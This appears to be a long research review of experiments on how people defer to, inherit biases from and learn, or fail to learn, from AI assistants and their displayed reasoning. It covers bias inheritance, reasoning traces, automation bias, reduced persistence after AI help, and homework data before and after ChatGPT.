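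How well people learn a strategy from an AI may depend on the model as well as on the kind of help it gives. In *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), 118 people discussed problem-solving strategies with a language model and then carried out the solutions on their own. People generally got better results with models that scored higher on standard tests, but there were significant exceptions. A model can apparently be good at solving problems without being equally good at helping people understand how. This fits Brinkmann and colleagues' view that a strategy must be learnable as well as effective. The study doesn't show that people adopted the strategies, though, because they carried out plans they had just discussed rather than using the same approach on new problems.

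### Repeating a machine's mistakes

People can also carry over an AI's errors. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked people to diagnose a made-up disease from images of dark and light cells. For half the participants, images with mostly dark cells were positive and those with mostly light cells were negative. The rule was reversed for the other half. For some participants, a simulated AI labelled each image. It was right about most images but always wrong about those with 40 per cent dark cells and 60 per cent light ones.

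The first experiment confirmed that people followed the AI's wrong labels while they could see them. In the second, 199 people classified 60 images, either with the AI or alone, and then everyone classified 25 more without it. People using the AI misclassified 35 per cent of the 40/60 images, compared with 6 per cent for those working alone. After the AI was gone, they still misclassified 18 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the group that had never used it.

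The second phase also included five images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no correct answer. People who had used the AI classified an average of 2.91 of them in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.15 for those who had not.

In the third experiment, 197 people worked both with and without the AI, some starting with it and others without it. Those who started with it misclassified 37 per cent of the 40/60 images, and then 33 per cent without it. Working alone first did not protect the others, whose error rate rose from 7 to 37 per cent when they began using the AI. About 81 per cent of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's recommendations, so noticing an AI's mistakes is evidently not enough to stop people repeating them.

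The same researchers have since replicated the effect. In the third experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 243 people did a similar task in which the AI was always wrong about images with 60 per cent dark cells. After the AI was gone, people who had used it without a warning about AI errors got 24 per cent of those images wrong, compared with 6 per cent for people who had never used it. The groups also differed in that the people who never used the AI had read the warning, but it is hard to see why that would have made them much better at counting cells.

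Vicente and Matute also discuss a medical case in which Kwong and colleagues found that a group of clinicians had unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out which criteria the model relied on.

It is unclear whether biased advice from a person would have the same effect. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), which studied a different task, included a version in which participants saw other people's answers instead of an AI's. When these participants later judged groups of faces by themselves, they did not amplify the small bias in the answers they had seen.

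Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for their 2023 results. People may have needed time to start looking carefully again after relying on the AI, or they may have learned a new rule from its labels. Responses to the images with equal numbers of dark and light cells favour the second explanation, because people who were merely inattentive would have had no reason to lean in the AI's direction.

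Still, the AI displayed no steps to copy, so this was not procedural adoption. People can evidently carry over an AI's judgments without seeing its reasoning. An experiment on narrated workflows should therefore include a group that sees the same answers without the narration. Otherwise, researchers might attribute to the narration an effect that the answers alone would have produced.

### Teaching people to reason, with and without ChatGPT

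*Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 1,053 first-year university students of economics, management and finance. The researchers, from Bocconi University, OpenAI and other institutions, assigned whole classes to receive a short training in causal reasoning, access to ChatGPT, both, or neither. If people easily pick up ways of reasoning from AI, ordinary access to ChatGPT might have some effect on how they argue.

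The training was a 12-question game that taught students to set out a chain of causes and effects, explain the mechanism behind each link, and state the conditions under which a claim would be false. Students without the training played a placebo game. Everyone then wrote up to 180 words of advice on getting more alumni to know about and use the university's merchandise shop.

In their texts, trained students explained mechanisms more than students who had neither training nor ChatGPT, by about 0.55 standard deviations, and used falsification more, by about 0.85. ChatGPT alone raised neither measure, but it made the chain from cause to effect more coherent by about 0.45 standard deviations. Training alone raised coherence by only 0.15. Students with both scored 0.48 higher on coherence than the sum of the two separate effects would predict.

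This suggests that using ChatGPT for a task does not by itself make people reason about mechanisms or test their claims, but a short lesson can get them to do both, even with ChatGPT available. The result is only weak evidence against procedural adoption, because the students had one session with GPT-4o, an older model, and the researchers did not ask them to watch it carry out research. The gain in coherence may also come from the chatbot's writing rather than the students' thinking.

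The effect of training also calls for some caution. The researchers told trained students to use what they had learned, and the students wrote their advice straight afterwards. With only 13 classes, differences between classes could have affected the results. Most importantly, there was no later test without AI, and Asirvatham and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the better recommendations reflected knowledge students had retained or output they had obtained "without acquiring anything".

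A student who looked only at the marks would have good reason to drop the method they had been taught and use ChatGPT. Access to ChatGPT raised the average mark by about 0.86 on a five-point scale, from 2.09 in the group with neither treatment, while training did not raise it. Texts with more falsification and more discussion of mechanisms tended to get lower marks once the researchers took other features into account. In Brinkmann and colleagues' terms, causal reasoning had no visible advantage.

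### How close researchers have come to a direct test

A direct test would need to randomly assign people to different procedures, test them later without AI, and record the steps they take. No published experiment on AI research assistants appears to have done all three.

Brinkmann and colleagues came close in their network game. They randomly assigned who could learn from a machine, tested people alone on new networks and recorded every move. But the moves in that game are the solution, so a player who copies them learns where to go, which is different from learning how to work it out.

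In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) had players steer a spider from the centre of a web to one of its corners, collecting rewards along the way. The rewards were hidden, but before moving, players could click to reveal them for a small fee each. The order of their clicks gave the researchers a record of how they planned, separate from the route they chose.

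In this game, the largest gains and losses are at the corners. An AI method calculated that the best procedure is to look there first and stop as soon as the highest possible reward appears. If no corner is clearly the best, the player should work backwards from the corners. The researchers built a tutor that judged each click by comparing it with the best one available:

loss = max Q(b, c′) − Q(b, c)

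Here b is what the player knows so far, c is the click the player made, and Q is the expected long-term value of a click. The maximum is over all possible clicks c′. When players made a poor click, the tutor made them wait and highlighted what they should have clicked instead.

In a test without the tutor, people it had trained started with a corner in 97.7 per cent of rounds, compared with 66.1 per cent for people who had practised without feedback and 64.5 per cent for those who had only been told which moves they should have made. On a scale from 0 (a random route) to 100 (the best possible score), the trained group averaged 94.4 points, against 77.0 without feedback and 73.5 with feedback on moves. Telling people the right moves evidently did not teach them how to find those moves, since that group did no better than the one without feedback.

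The benefit also extended to a harder flight-planning game, which had five steps instead of three. Trained players who took this test immediately scored 74.6, compared with about 57 in each of the other groups. In another experiment, with a 24-hour delay, trained players scored 81.2 and again did significantly better.

This is the best evidence that people can learn a procedure from an AI system and keep using it for at least a day. But the participants learned by practising with corrections, which a narrated workflow does not give. In another experiment, Callaway and colleagues separately tested the two parts of the feedback, information about the better click and an unpleasant wait. The information probably helped, but the wait seemed to matter more. People who simply watch an assistant plan might therefore learn much less.

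Other studies are closer to everyday use but did not test how people reasoned after the AI was gone. *In-Browser Agents for Search Assistance* (2026) tracked people's searches for a week without an assistant and for two weeks with one that made suggestions. Their average query grew from 3.5 to 4.1 terms, and the average session fell from 6.8 to 5.2 queries. But the assistant was still on when these changes were measured, so they may have disappeared without it. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) varied how much of an AI's reasoning people saw, but measured whether they agreed with its answer, not how they later reasoned on their own.

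Callaway and colleagues' game would suit the missing experiment. Two groups could watch an assistant narrate how it plans the same route through the web, with the assistant inspecting the corners first for one group and working outwards from the centre for the other. A third group would see only the route. A day later, everyone would plan a new route alone. If people's clicks followed the order they had watched, the narration would have changed how they plan, since all three groups had seen the same route.

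## Experiments on how visible AI reasoning affects judgment

Most experiments on AI advice test what people decide while the AI is still on the screen. Several recent ones also vary how much of the AI's reasoning people can see. These recent experiments measure how much people defer to the AI, not whether they adopt its reasoning procedures.

### Deference without reasons

In a flight-simulation experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999, students made both omission and commission errors with an automated aid, even though it gave no explanations.

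Experts also defer to AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

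People will evidently follow a machine without being given reasons. Adding reasons could help them by exposing a mistake, or it could make a wrong answer more convincing. *Augmentation or erosion* calls it plausible that fluent, confident text makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

The newer experiments mostly measure commission errors, because researchers can easily insert a wrong answer and count how many people accept it. Omission errors are harder to study but may matter more for AI research assistants, whose users rarely know what a search missed.

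### When the AI lacks a key fact

Chen, Gao and Liang tested visible reasoning on people who knew something the AI did not. For *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, they recruited 752 people online to act as hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. The chance that a candidate was a correct hire depended on a weighted sum:

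1 × education + 1.2 × experience + 1.5 × personality fit

Participants did not know the weights and had to infer them from ten past hiring decisions. The AI, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the same ten decisions but was never given the ratings for personality fit, which represented what an interviewer learns by meeting someone. This could easily mislead it. For example, a candidate rated 4, 4 and 1 has a weighted sum of 10.3, lower than the 11.1 of a candidate rated 3 on everything, but looks better on the first two ratings alone.

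For the first 20 candidates, participants did not see personality fit either. For the next 20, they saw it, and the researchers told them explicitly that the AI did not. For each candidate, participants made a decision alone, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for every correct decision, first or final, but did not find out which ones were correct.

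The researchers randomly assigned participants to see different amounts of reasoning. One group saw only a spinner with the words "AI is thinking". Another saw a brief line of reasoning that led to the recommendation. The third saw that line followed by two more that reached the same conclusion. The text appeared word by word, as it does in commercial products, so that people would read it.

When participants had the same information as the AI, their final decisions agreed with it 88.7 per cent of the time if it showed no reasoning, 90.0 per cent if it showed brief reasoning and 90.7 per cent if it showed extensive reasoning. Once participants also knew about personality fit, they had good grounds to disagree more often. Agreement fell to 77.3 per cent without reasoning, but only to 81.3 per cent with brief reasoning and 81.7 per cent with extensive reasoning.

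People who saw the AI's reasoning also made less use of what they knew. The extra fact raised the accuracy of final decisions by 18.2 percentage points in the group without reasoning, 16.2 points with brief reasoning and 15.0 points with extensive reasoning.

*Anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, does not easily explain this. Participants committed to their own answer before they saw the AI's. All three groups also saw recommendations from the same AI, so the recommendations themselves should have influenced each group about equally. The difference must come from the displayed reasoning or from something that went with it, such as spending more time considering the AI's position.

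The effects are small, however. An extra four points of agreement is less than one candidate in 20, and the largest loss in accuracy gain, 3.2 points, is about one candidate in 30. Part of that loss may reflect a higher starting point. Chen and colleagues report that reasoning made people slightly more accurate in the first phase, when the AI was the better judge and following it helped, so they had less room to improve.

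The amount of reasoning made little difference to how often people agreed with the AI. Perhaps people respond to the AI giving reasons and pay little attention to what the reasons are. Or the first line of reasoning may have been enough to persuade them, since the other two only supported the same recommendation.

### Full traces, summaries and plain answers

Commercial assistants usually show a summary of the model's reasoning, while some open models show all of it. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Explaining Too Much*. They gave 559 people ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test. One group saw only the AI's answer, another saw the answer with a summary of the reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning first and had to press a button to reveal the answer. The researchers chose the problems so that the AI models solved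 exactly half of them, which meant that anyone who copied every answer would score 5 out of 10.

People who saw only answers scored 6.18 on average and those who saw summaries scored 6.11, which is not a reliable difference. Those who saw full traces scored 5.46. Yet all three groups thought they had solved about eight problems, so the full-trace group overestimated itself the most, by 2.44 problems, compared with 1.96 for the summary group and 1.74 for the answer-only group. Both kinds of reasoning also raised trust in the AI, from 3.61 on a five-point scale to 3.83 with summaries and 3.80 with full traces.

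The result for full traces is hard to interpret because the traces came from a different model. The other groups used GPT-5, whose full traces are hidden, so the full-trace group used gpt-oss-20b. The two models solved the same number of the chosen problems but may have differed in how convincing their mistakes were. The comparison between summaries and plain answers doesn't have this problem, and it is closer to what most users see. In that comparison, seeing summaries made people trust the AI more but did not make them any better at the problems.

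Fernandes and colleagues also asked people how they had used the AI. About 35 per cent of the full-trace group and 28 per cent of the summary group had mainly taken their answers from it. About 21 per cent of the full-trace group and 29 per cent of the summary group had worked out their own answer and then compared it with the AI's. One of these people had "reasoned through the problem myself" while the trace was being written. Another 31 per cent of the full-trace group had used the trace as a guide, for example to break problems down. If the educational theories are right, the people who used it as a guide seem the most likely to have learned a procedure, but the experiment gave no one a problem to solve alone afterwards.

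Enjoyment may help explain why people overestimated their scores. Those who found the interaction more interesting and exciting overestimated more, and trust did not reliably predict overestimation once the researchers controlled for enjoyment. This part of the evidence is only correlational. The researchers suggest that people mistake the ease of reading a fluent explanation for understanding the problem.

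People who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their own thinking while using AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others did. This is a reason to be cautious about any study that asks people to describe how they reason with AI.

### A disagreement within one study's figures

People in the logic experiment could in principle solve the problems themselves. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studies how explanations affect people who cannot. The participants had a high-school education, and the problems were mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. Each person judged whether eight AI answers were right, and half of the answers were wrong.

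There were five versions of the study, with 25 people in each. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw the full reasoning trace from the model DeepSeek R1, a summary of that trace, an argument for the answer that another model had written afterwards, or arguments both for and against it. The main measure was

false trust = wrong answers judged correct / all answers judged correct

| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
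|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the full trace accepted almost 15 percentage points more of the correct answers than people who saw no explanation, and about the same share of the wrong ones. These figures do not support the researchers' conclusion that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation, which the researchers attribute to those participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. Only the one-sided argument led people to accept more wrong answers, and only by about four points.

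The study is too small to settle the matter. Each group made about 100 judgments of correct answers and 100 of wrong ones. Even the 15-point difference is only a little more than twice its standard error, and the standard error assumes that each person's judgments were independent, which they probably were not. Most of the other differences could easily be due to chance.

More worryingly, people judged answers less accurately when they found the full trace helpful. When they said that it had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7 per cent of the time, and 55.8 per cent of their judgments were right. When they said that it had not helped, they accepted 35.6 per cent of answers, and 66.7 per cent of their judgments were right. They may have taken the feeling of understanding as a sign that the answer was correct. They may also have called a trace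 helpful because they had already decided to believe the answer.

Traces also seemed to affect people differently depending on what they knew. Among people who said they did not know how to solve a problem, 58.9 per cent of judgments were right with the full trace and 46.7 per cent with only the answer. Among those who said they knew the solution immediately, the figures were 63.6 per cent with the trace and 80.0 per cent with only the answer. As in Chen and colleagues' study, people with useful knowledge of their own seem to do worse when they read the AI's reasoning. But few people knew the solutions, and those who saw a summary did about as well as those who saw only the answer.

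### Radiologists who benefited from explanations

A larger experiment with experts contradicts the more pessimistic findings. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases from short descriptions and scans. Some worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a list of its five most likely diagnoses, or a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation.

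Radiologists who saw the step-by-step explanations were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis. The explanations did not seem to make them more likely to accept wrong diagnoses. When both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version 30.4 per cent of the time, compared with 30.6 per cent in similar cases for those who got a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Radiologists who saw the list of five followed its first suggestion in 80 per cent of such cases.

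It is less clear how much the explanations helped, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made its diagnoses slightly more accurate, with 16 of 20 correct, compared with 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues therefore separately analysed the cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in every format, and found no significant effect of the step-by-step explanations. But this check excluded the cases where the AI's help mattered most, and a different analysis that adjusted for the AI's correctness still favoured the explanations.

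These experts may have benefited because they could check the AI's explanations. A radiologist, for example, can look at a scan for the features described in the explanation. In the hiring experiment, the AI could argue well from education and experience and still be wrong because of personality fit, so people could not have found the mistake by checking its reasoning. In the logic problems, people had everything they needed to check the AI's reasoning, but checking it properly was probably about as hard as solving the problem.

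*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI-generated lists of possible diagnoses improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not of specialists. Biased AI answers greatly reduced the improvement, and additional step-by-step reasoning did not restore it.

If visible reasoning helps by letting people check it, a narrated workflow should help Henrik notice that the assistant has misread a magnesium study, provided he opens the link. It would do little to alert him to a study the assistant never found.

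### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports the highest rates of deference in recent experiments with chatbots. Its experiments used puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

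In the first experiment, 359 people solved seven such puzzles in a laboratory. About a third worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short rationale.

People working alone solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to be right and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence rating to 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

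Across three experiments with 1,372 people, those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 73.2 per cent of the time. They rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle 19.7 per cent of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1 per cent of the time.

The figure of 73.2 per cent is easy to misread because it covers only the puzzles on which people asked for help. In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on 52.8 per cent of the puzzles for which it was set to be wrong, and followed 79.8 per cent of the wrong answers it gave, so they took a wrong answer from it on about 42 per cent of such puzzles. The fall in accuracy of about 14 percentage points is a better measure of the harm, because people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong and many would have made a mistake anyway.

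Shaw and Nave then tested whether payment and feedback would make people more careful. In the third experiment, 450 people had access to the chatbot for all but one puzzle. Some of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether each answer was right. These people rejected 42.3 per cent of the wrong answers they got from the chatbot, compared with 20.0 per cent for people without payment or feedback. Their accuracy when the chatbot was set to be wrong rose from 30.7 to 45.5 per cent. In the combined analysis, people with payment and feedback still followed 57.9 per cent of the wrong answers they received.

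Payment and feedback helped at least as much on the one puzzle that people had to solve without the chatbot, where accuracy rose from 42.4 to 64.2 per cent. The participants may therefore have tried harder at every puzzle without becoming especially suspicious of the AI. It's also unclear whether the money or the feedback mattered more, because people got both or neither. Feedback of this kind would be hard to provide in real research, where nobody tells Henrik straight after he reads a report whether its conclusion is correct.

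In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. The time limit made them less likely to catch the AI's mistakes. In the combined analysis, people under time pressure rejected a wrong answer and then solved the puzzle in only 6.2 per cent of cases.

Shaw and Nave distinguish cognitive surrender, in which people stop deliberating and treat the AI's judgment as their own, from automation bias, which they see as a matter of specific errors. Their measure does not capture this distinction. They count anyone who consults the AI and follows a wrong answer as having surrendered, but Skitka would have called that a commission error. Even a participant who checked the rationale carefully and missed the flaw would count as having surrendered. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that people follow wrong answers than that they stop thinking.

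They also don't measure the effect of visible reasoning, since the chatbot gave a rationale whether it was right or wrong. Shaw and Nave suggest that transparent explanations could encourage people to think. The hiring and logic experiments give little support to that idea, though the radiologists' results are more favourable.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports another experiment, in which AI advice made people less willing to admit they didn't know an answer, even when the advice was wrong and they had a financial incentive to be accurate. An overseer who is less willing to admit uncertainty may also be less likely to ask for a second opinion.

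### Judgments closer to real work

Many decisions that people make with AI lack the clear answers that puzzles have. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which people screened 48 proposals. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 members of the wider community screened the proposals, which were entries to a 2024 health equity competition run by MIT Solve. Some screeners worked without AI, some saw only its recommendations, and some saw a written rationale with each recommendation.

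Across 3,002 decisions, Lane and colleagues found that the written rationales increased people's reliance on the AI instead of strengthening their oversight of it. They also report signs that the rationales may have led screeners to reject more unconventional proposals with high potential. That would be a serious problem in a competition meant to find new ideas. Such mistakes are harder to establish than errors in a puzzle, because someone has to judge which rejected proposals were promising.

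This is further evidence, from a realistic task, that reasons persuade people. But the rationales justified the AI's recommendation rather than giving a running account of how the AI had reached it. A screener who read them would have seen what a good case for rejection looks like, but not necessarily how to assess a proposal.

A randomized trial tested whether AI training protects physicians from bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the trial took place in the summer of 2025 at several medical institutions in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o if they wished. One group got advice without errors, and the other got advice into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant mistakes.

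About 70 per cent of the physicians in both groups consulted the chatbot. Those who got the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The course evidently did not fully protect them from the AI's mistakes, which fits the 2010 review's conclusion that training cannot prevent automation bias. But every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether they would have done worse without it. The trial also did not vary how much of the AI's reasoning they saw.

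### What people do when the AI is gone

In all of these experiments, people had access to the AI when they gave the answers that the researchers analysed. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern how well people judge themselves in the moment, not what they learn over time. Shaw and Nave likewise describe their experiments as a snapshot from a single set of exposures.

Chen and colleagues may already have the data for a partial test of whether displayed reasoning has any effect beyond deference. Their participants made a first decision alone for each of 40 candidates. After the first few candidates, two of the three groups had repeatedly watched the AI weigh education against experience, while the third had seen only a spinner. If the reasoning changed how people judge, the first decisions of those two groups should gradually have come to reflect the AI's weighting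 more than the third group's did. The comparisons they report are of final decisions, which people made with the AI's recommendation in view.

Even a clear result from such an analysis would show only that people had copied how an AI weighs two ratings. The hiring task involved no searching and almost no steps that people could have reordered, and the next recommendation always came within a few moments.

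## Effort and learning after AI help: laboratory and classroom studies

Experiments that take the AI away usually measure how well people do without it, and seldom how they go about the work. In several recent experiments, people who had used AI did worse afterwards than people who had not. This carry-over could have at least three causes. People may have missed out on practice, become less willing to try, or adopted a poor procedure from the AI.

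### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, Grace Liu and colleagues gave 354 people 15 fraction problems each. A randomly chosen 191 of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed it without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on correct answers.

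On the last three problems, people who had used the assistant solved 57 per cent and skipped 20 per cent, compared with 74 per cent and 11 per cent for people who had worked alone throughout. The gaps were 0.45 standard deviations for solving and 0.27 for skipping.

Part of this difference probably came from how the researchers excluded participants. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could reach that score by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only six of the 191 with AI. So the AI group probably kept more people who were bad at fractions.

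The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by giving everyone three easy problems before anyone had help. The gap in solving shrank to 0.20 standard deviations, with a solve rate of 71 per cent for people who had had AI help and 77 per cent for those who had worked alone. The difference in skipping, 10 per cent against 7 per cent, was no longer statistically significant. Even the smaller gap in solving may be slightly overstated, since the instructions encouraged only the people working alone to use pen and paper and take their time.

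The third experiment found the effect in reading as well as arithmetic. In it, 201 people answered reading questions in the style of the SAT, an American college admission test. Some had AI for the first five questions and others did not, then everyone answered three more without it. On those three, the AI group got 76 per cent right and skipped 8 per cent, while the other group got 89 per cent right and skipped 1 per cent.

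At the end of the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not used | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| No assistant available | 277 | 77% | 7% |

Liu and colleagues did not randomly assign people to ask for hints or answers, and they say that the comparison is not necessarily causal. It therefore does not establish that answers are harmful and hints are harmless. People who ignored the assistant did better than people who never had one, which suggests that those who found fractions easy saw less reason to ask for help. The groups did not differ significantly on the first three problems, but these may have been too easy to reveal a difference in ability.

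It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. Each experiment took about 15 minutes, and the unaided test followed immediately. One of the three final fraction problems was an exact repeat of an earlier one, so part of the test may have measured how well people remembered a problem that one group had worked out for themselves.

### Learning a new tool and knowing one's own code

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could consult a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz about Trio without AI.

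The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent, according to InfoQ (2026). The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, about 15 per cent of the marks rather than 17, but it is large either way. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was largest for debugging, the skill of finding out why code fails. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which Shen and Tamkin think is why they learned more. This gap matters because people need debugging skills to check code that an AI has written.

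The researchers also watched recordings of people's screens and sorted the AI users into six groups by how they used the AI. The seven people who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65 per cent on the quiz and took about 22 minutes over the tasks. The four who had the AI write everything averaged 39 per cent and took 19.5 minutes. Another four, who kept asking the AI to check or repair their code, had the lowest average, 24 per cent, and were the slowest, at 31 minutes.

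Two people worked almost exactly like those who delegated everything, letting the AI write the code, but then asked it questions until they understood the result. They averaged 86 per cent on the quiz. Because the groups were so small and people chose their own way of working, these figures are little more than suggestions for a later experiment. The quiz also tested knowledge of Trio, not how people would go about learning the next library by themselves.

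*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested whether people understand code they have just produced with AI. Thirty-five students, academics and professional developers each wrote one short program alone and another with a chatbot, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs and asked the participants to find them without AI.

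People found 88.5 per cent of the errors in the program they had written alone, 80 per cent in the one they had written with the chatbot, and 66.9 per cent in the one they had never seen. They said they had found 59.3 per cent of the errors in the code they had written alone by remembering the original, compared with 34.3 per cent for the chatbot-assisted code. Five people thought their own mistakes while programming had taught them where to look.

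The chatbot saved people about ten minutes of programming, and they then spent only about half a minute longer looking for the errors. But they also missed more errors, and the programs were very short.

The screen recordings from this experiment, a rare record of how people worked, show that they checked their programs in much the same way whether or not they had used the chatbot. For example, 25 ran the supplied tests when working alone and 27 when working with the chatbot. They understood the chatbot-assisted code less well but do not seem to have compensated with extra checks.

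AI research assistants do more of the work than this chatbot did, so their users may understand even less of the result. Oertel and colleagues cite some evidence for this from a study of 54 students by Balepur and colleagues. Those who built a website with a coding agent, which carries out many steps by itself, did substantially worse on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot.

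### A little help and a lot

Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, looked more closely at how much help people take. Their 132 participants solved puzzles that involved putting six objects in order from a set of clues. Everyone worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without AI, and then alone again. The "AI" was a simple simulation that was always right. Each request for help revealed the position of either one object or three, depending on the group, and slightly lowered the participant's score.

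The researchers matched people who used the AI with non-users who had performed similarly at the start. Those who asked for help on more than 40 per cent of the puzzles later placed an average of 4.15 objects correctly, compared with 4.99 for their matches. Lighter users placed 4.95, compared with 4.61 for theirs. This small advantage could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but the study found no sign that occasional help did harm.

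People chose how much help to take, and matching them on early performance cannot remove all other differences between them. Heavy users may already have been getting bored, for instance. The comparison between randomly assigned groups gives weaker evidence of harm. People who could reveal three positions did about as well afterwards as people who had no AI. Those who could reveal only one did somewhat worse, but the difference was again not quite significant (p = 0.08).

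The help that revealed three positions also seems to have suited some people better than others. Among those who had it, the initially weaker half asked for it on 37 per cent of puzzles and the stronger half on 22 per cent. The weaker half did much worse in the final stage but were slightly more likely to say that they had "found a strategy".

### Homework before and after ChatGPT

Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested AI help with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Some had unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) reports that these students did 48 per cent better during practice but 17 per cent worse in an exam without AI than students who had practised without it. Other students had a guarded tutor designed to support their learning, which partly reduced the harm, according to Liu and colleagues.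 The students did not choose which kind of help they got, unlike the people who asked for hints with fractions, so this result is better evidence that the design of the help matters.

Rismanchian and colleagues wanted to know whether something similar had happened in ordinary homework. Surveys had found little change in how often students admit to cheating, so the researchers looked at what students did, using records of 3.2 million learning interactions from 2015 to 2025 on ALEKS, a widely used American website for learning mathematics.

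Their method relies on the difference between two kinds of problem. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy the answer back within seconds. A graph problem on ALEKS requires the student to read a plot and move things around on the screen, which made it much harder to hand over. If students were using chatbots, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to graph problems after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The researchers estimated

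log(time) = topic effect + quarter effect + β × W × T

Here W is 1 for a word problem and 0 for a graph problem, and T is the number of quarters since ChatGPT's release. The topic effect allows for some topics always taking longer, and the quarter effect for anything that changed both kinds of problem at once. For college students β was −0.0284, so over 11 quarters the relative time on word problems changed by

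e^(11 × −0.0284) − 1 ≈ −27 per cent

The time students spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 31 per cent in high school and 9 per cent in middle school. It did not change detectably in the fifth grade, where children are about ten. It also did not fall in supervised college placement tests, which makes it unlikely that students had simply become quicker at word problems.

To test whether students were also learning less, the researchers analysed 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions in supervised placement tests. The odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) fell by 25 per cent for word problems relative to graph problems. For a student with a 60 per cent chance of solving a word problem, that drop would reduce the chance to about 53 per cent. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85 per cent, presumably because students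 could consult a chatbot.

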